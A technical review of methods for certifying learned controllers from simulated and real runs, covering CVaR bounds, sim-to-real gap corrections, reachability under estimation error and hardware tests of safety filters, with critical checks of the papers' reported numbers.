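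One likely reason is that Γ compares the two cars at the same moment. A car that follows the same path slightly later counts as far away, although it comes no closer to the walls. An engineer with paired runs can instead use the difference in loss, D = Z′ − Z. Subadditivity gives CVaR_α(Z′) ≤ CVaR_α(Z) + CVaR_α(D), which is never looser than the bound with Γ because D cannot exceed Γ.

The transferred bounds identify the two best controllers, 6 and 5, but rank controller 2 last, although it is third best by direct estimate. The dropped-ray values alone predict the order better, with only controllers 2 and 4 swapped.

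### The underwater vehicle

For the underwater vehicle, a detailed physics engine stood in for the real system, and the model was a partly linearised version of that engine. If the vehicle strayed too close to the pipeline or too far from it, it had to return to the permitted range within a set time. The team tested four controllers, named after a setting used in training. Each controller ran 5,000 times on the model and 300 times on the physics engine, for three simulated minutes per run. The values are again CVaR over the worst tenth.

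| Controller | Linearised model | Physics engine | Transferred bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −7.0 | −4.4 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 2.3 | 13.1 | 43.1 |
| 30 | −5.3 | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| 50 | −7.4 | −5.5 | 16.2 |

The model ranks the four controllers correctly, but controller 30 passes on the model and fails on the physics engine. A limit on VaR would have missed this failure. Controller 30's VaR rose only from −8.3 to −6.0, so the increase in CVaR came from a small share of very bad runs. The transferred bounds are positive for all four controllers and could not certify any of them.

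The physics-engine values cannot all be valid 95% bounds if the same loss limit b applies to all four controllers. With 300 runs, the DKW bound assigns the loss b to 71% of the tail. Controller 15's value implies that b is at least 13.1, which would put the bounds for controllers 10 and 50 near +7, so the reported values are better read as sample estimates. The DKW correction is small for the racing car, which had 50,000 runs. If no loss exceeds 0.25 metres, the correction adds at most about 2 centimetres, and the training-simulator values stay negative.

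### Correcting a simulator with real runs

A few real runs can correct many simulated ones. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) rebuild each real test scene in a simulator, with the same object in the same place. They average the simulated scores over many scenes and add the average difference between real and simulated scores in the scenes they tested both ways. This corrects the simulator's bias even if the random influences on a real run differ from those on its simulated counterpart. For robot arms handling objects, the method needed 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials than real testing alone, but it gave no benefit when the simulator was too inaccurate.

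Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, need no pairs. Their method tests every candidate value μ for the mean of a score y between 0 and 1:

1. Start with a wealth of 1 for each candidate μ.
2. Before each real run, choose a stake λ using the predictions of several simulators.
3. After the run, multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(y − μ).
4. Reject μ once its wealth reaches 1/δ.

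If μ is the true mean, wealth does not grow on average, whatever the stakes, so the probability of ever rejecting μ is at most δ. This holds however wrong the simulators are, because they only influence the stakes. For example, let y be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, with μ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Staking the maximum on success every time rejects μ after 29 successes, as many as the binomial bound requires. But a single failure would reduce the wealth to zero, and good simulators help to choose a more sensible stake.

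The guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, so the engineer can check the results after each run and stop at any point. Chen and Weng tested the method on results from a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a mobile manipulator. Their intervals were on average about 52% narrower than those of comparable methods, and about 32% narrower with at most 30 real runs.

Both methods bound a mean, so they can also bound CVaR through the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with a fixed t. The score is then (Z − t)+/(b − t), and dividing by α increases the number of real runs needed. Suppose the underwater vehicle's loss cannot exceed 3 metres and every real run keeps a margin of at least 0.2 metres. Certifying CVaR ≤ 0 at α = 0.1 with 95% confidence then takes about 480 real runs.

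### Allowing for a stated shift

Vincent and colleagues widen their simulation bounds to allow for a difference between the simulated and real loss distributions. The allowed difference defines an ambiguity set, and the engineer has to supply its size. With the DKW band, the largest gap between the two distribution functions again adds to ε.

For controller 4 of the racing car, the reported VaR and CVaR imply a gap of at least about 0.07 between the training simulator and the dropped-ray model. At α = 0.1, allowing for this gap and the sampling error means setting about three quarters of the tail to b.

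Real runs can measure the gap, but they are expensive. Even if the simulated distribution is known exactly, it takes about 600 real runs to show with 95% confidence that the true gap is at most 0.05 larger than the measured one. That many runs would also be enough to bound CVaR directly at α = 0.1.

#### A gap for each state and command

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) gives a method for finding a function γ(x, u) that bounds the gap at each step between a simple model's next state and the average next state in a detailed simulator. The method then designs the controller as if γ were the size of a disturbance.

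In the detailed simulator, a small wheeled robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs when it used a controller designed for an earlier gap function, which ignored the simulator's randomness. With the new controller, it had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting state. This result alone shows with 95% confidence that the new controller's failure probability from that state is at most 0.3%.

The formal guarantee, stated as 95.95%, covers only the expected trajectory, which can pass safely between two obstacles while individual runs hit them. The printed gap is also implausibly large, because it allows a position error of about 11 centimetres in each direction per step, while the robot can move at most 1 centimetre. If such errors could occur at every step, no controller could be guaranteed to avoid an obstacle. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measuring the gap between the model and a real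 robot to future work.

### Errors in the estimated state

Many controllers act on a state estimate from a camera network or a navigation filter. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that this estimate equals x + e, where x is the true state and the error e stays within known limits. When the controller acts on this estimate, the closed loop's only outside inputs are the disturbance and e. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability then computes, for every state on a grid, how close the loop comes to failure under the worst errors.

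They applied the method to an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. The limits on the estimation error e came from the network's errors on simulated test images. If the limits cover up to 99.68% of those errors, an aircraft that starts on the centreline is safe for 20 seconds. If they cover 99.7%, the aircraft is unsafe with the original controller but safe with some other settings of the controller's two gains.

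With 99.68% coverage per image, 72% of the 20-second runs would contain at least one error beyond the limits if the camera took 20 images per second and the errors were independent. The certificate does not cover those runs, although one such error would not necessarily cause a failure.

The other example is a rover that avoids obstacles in the dark. Its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second in each direction until the rover turns on its headlights. The team bounded the commands of its neural controller with α,β-CROWN and computed when the lights must come on. For the grid-based controller that the network imitates, 10,000 random simulations per starting state missed many unsafe states. Independent errors partly cancel over a run, but poor lighting could cause a persistent error that would not cancel.

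In a simpler rover problem, the set-propagation tool NNV 2.0 returned unsafe regions 1.9 to 3.2 times as large. Both vehicles have only three state variables, few enough to compute on a grid.

### Adjusting the controller during operation

A fixed set of test runs cannot cover a change that happens after deployment, so *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* adjusts a setting λ after every round. A larger λ makes the system more aggressive. After a loss R, the method computes t + (R − t)+/α. It lowers λ if the result is above the target and raises λ if the result is below. It also keeps adjusting t.

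After T rounds, the CVaR of all losses so far exceeds the target by at most C/√T, even if an adversary chooses the conditions. For losses between 0 and 1 and α = 0.1, the constants in the proof give a C of about 32, so guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.05 takes about 400,000 rounds. The method needs a fallback with the lowest possible loss, such as leaving the machine switched off.

The guarantee covers this long-run record, not the next run. In a record of 400,000 runs, 1,000 consecutive crashes would raise CVaR at α = 0.1 by at most 0.025. The tests controlled toxic language-model outputs and an investment portfolio, where realised CVaR stayed close to the target. Both systems can continue after a bad round, whereas a crash may destroy the machine or injure someone.

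### Tests on real robots

Most recent hardware tests have been of safety filters. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) tested one on a four-legged robot crossing a slanted, slippery ramp. The team built the filter from disturbances measured over 5,000 steps on the same course. The robot succeeded in four of five runs with this filter, but consistently left the safe set with an unfiltered controller or a filter that ignored disturbances. With one failure in only five runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 66%.

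*LEAP-CBF* (2026) deliberately tested its safety filter in conditions that differed from the training model. During training, a small drone flew at constant speed and heading, but in the test it randomly turned towards a walking robot. In one such encounter, the robot collided with the drone when using a filter based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but avoided it when using the new filter.

In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a delivery robot used a learned barrier function to avoid pedestrians. The function briefly indicated an unsafe state because of model errors and sensor noise, but the robot hit nobody because the designers had added a physical buffer to the safety distance. The same happened in a test with a small quadrotor. These runs do not prove that the buffer is large enough for other runs.

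### Which assumptions data can check

| Assumption | What data can show |
|---|---|
| Simulated and real losses have similar distributions | A bound on the gap, for the conditions tested |
| Estimation errors rarely exceed a limit | A bound on how often they do, for similar conditions |
| An error, disturbance or loss never exceeds a limit | Only that the limit is too low |
| A Lipschitz constant is large enough | Only that it is too small |
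| Future conditions will match the test conditions | Nothing in advance, though monitoring can detect some changes later |
| A real run and a simulated run share the same random influences | Usually nothing, because nobody can observe them all |

Maximums estimated from data are especially easy to mistake for proven bounds. The racing-car study set Δ to the largest distance found in 5,000 pairs, which shows with 95% confidence only that at most 0.06% of pairs are further apart than Δ. Sangeerth and colleagues estimate their Lipschitz constants from samples, and a steep change between sampled points can be missed. For a network with known weights, a verifier can prove an upper bound on the constant, but a real floor or motor has no exact equations to analyse.

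Engineers can sometimes enforce a limit on the loss instead of assuming one. For example, if the loss is based on the speed at impact, a speed governor that works independently of the learned controller caps that speed and so provides the limit b. The certificate then depends on the governor's reliability, which engineers can test separately.
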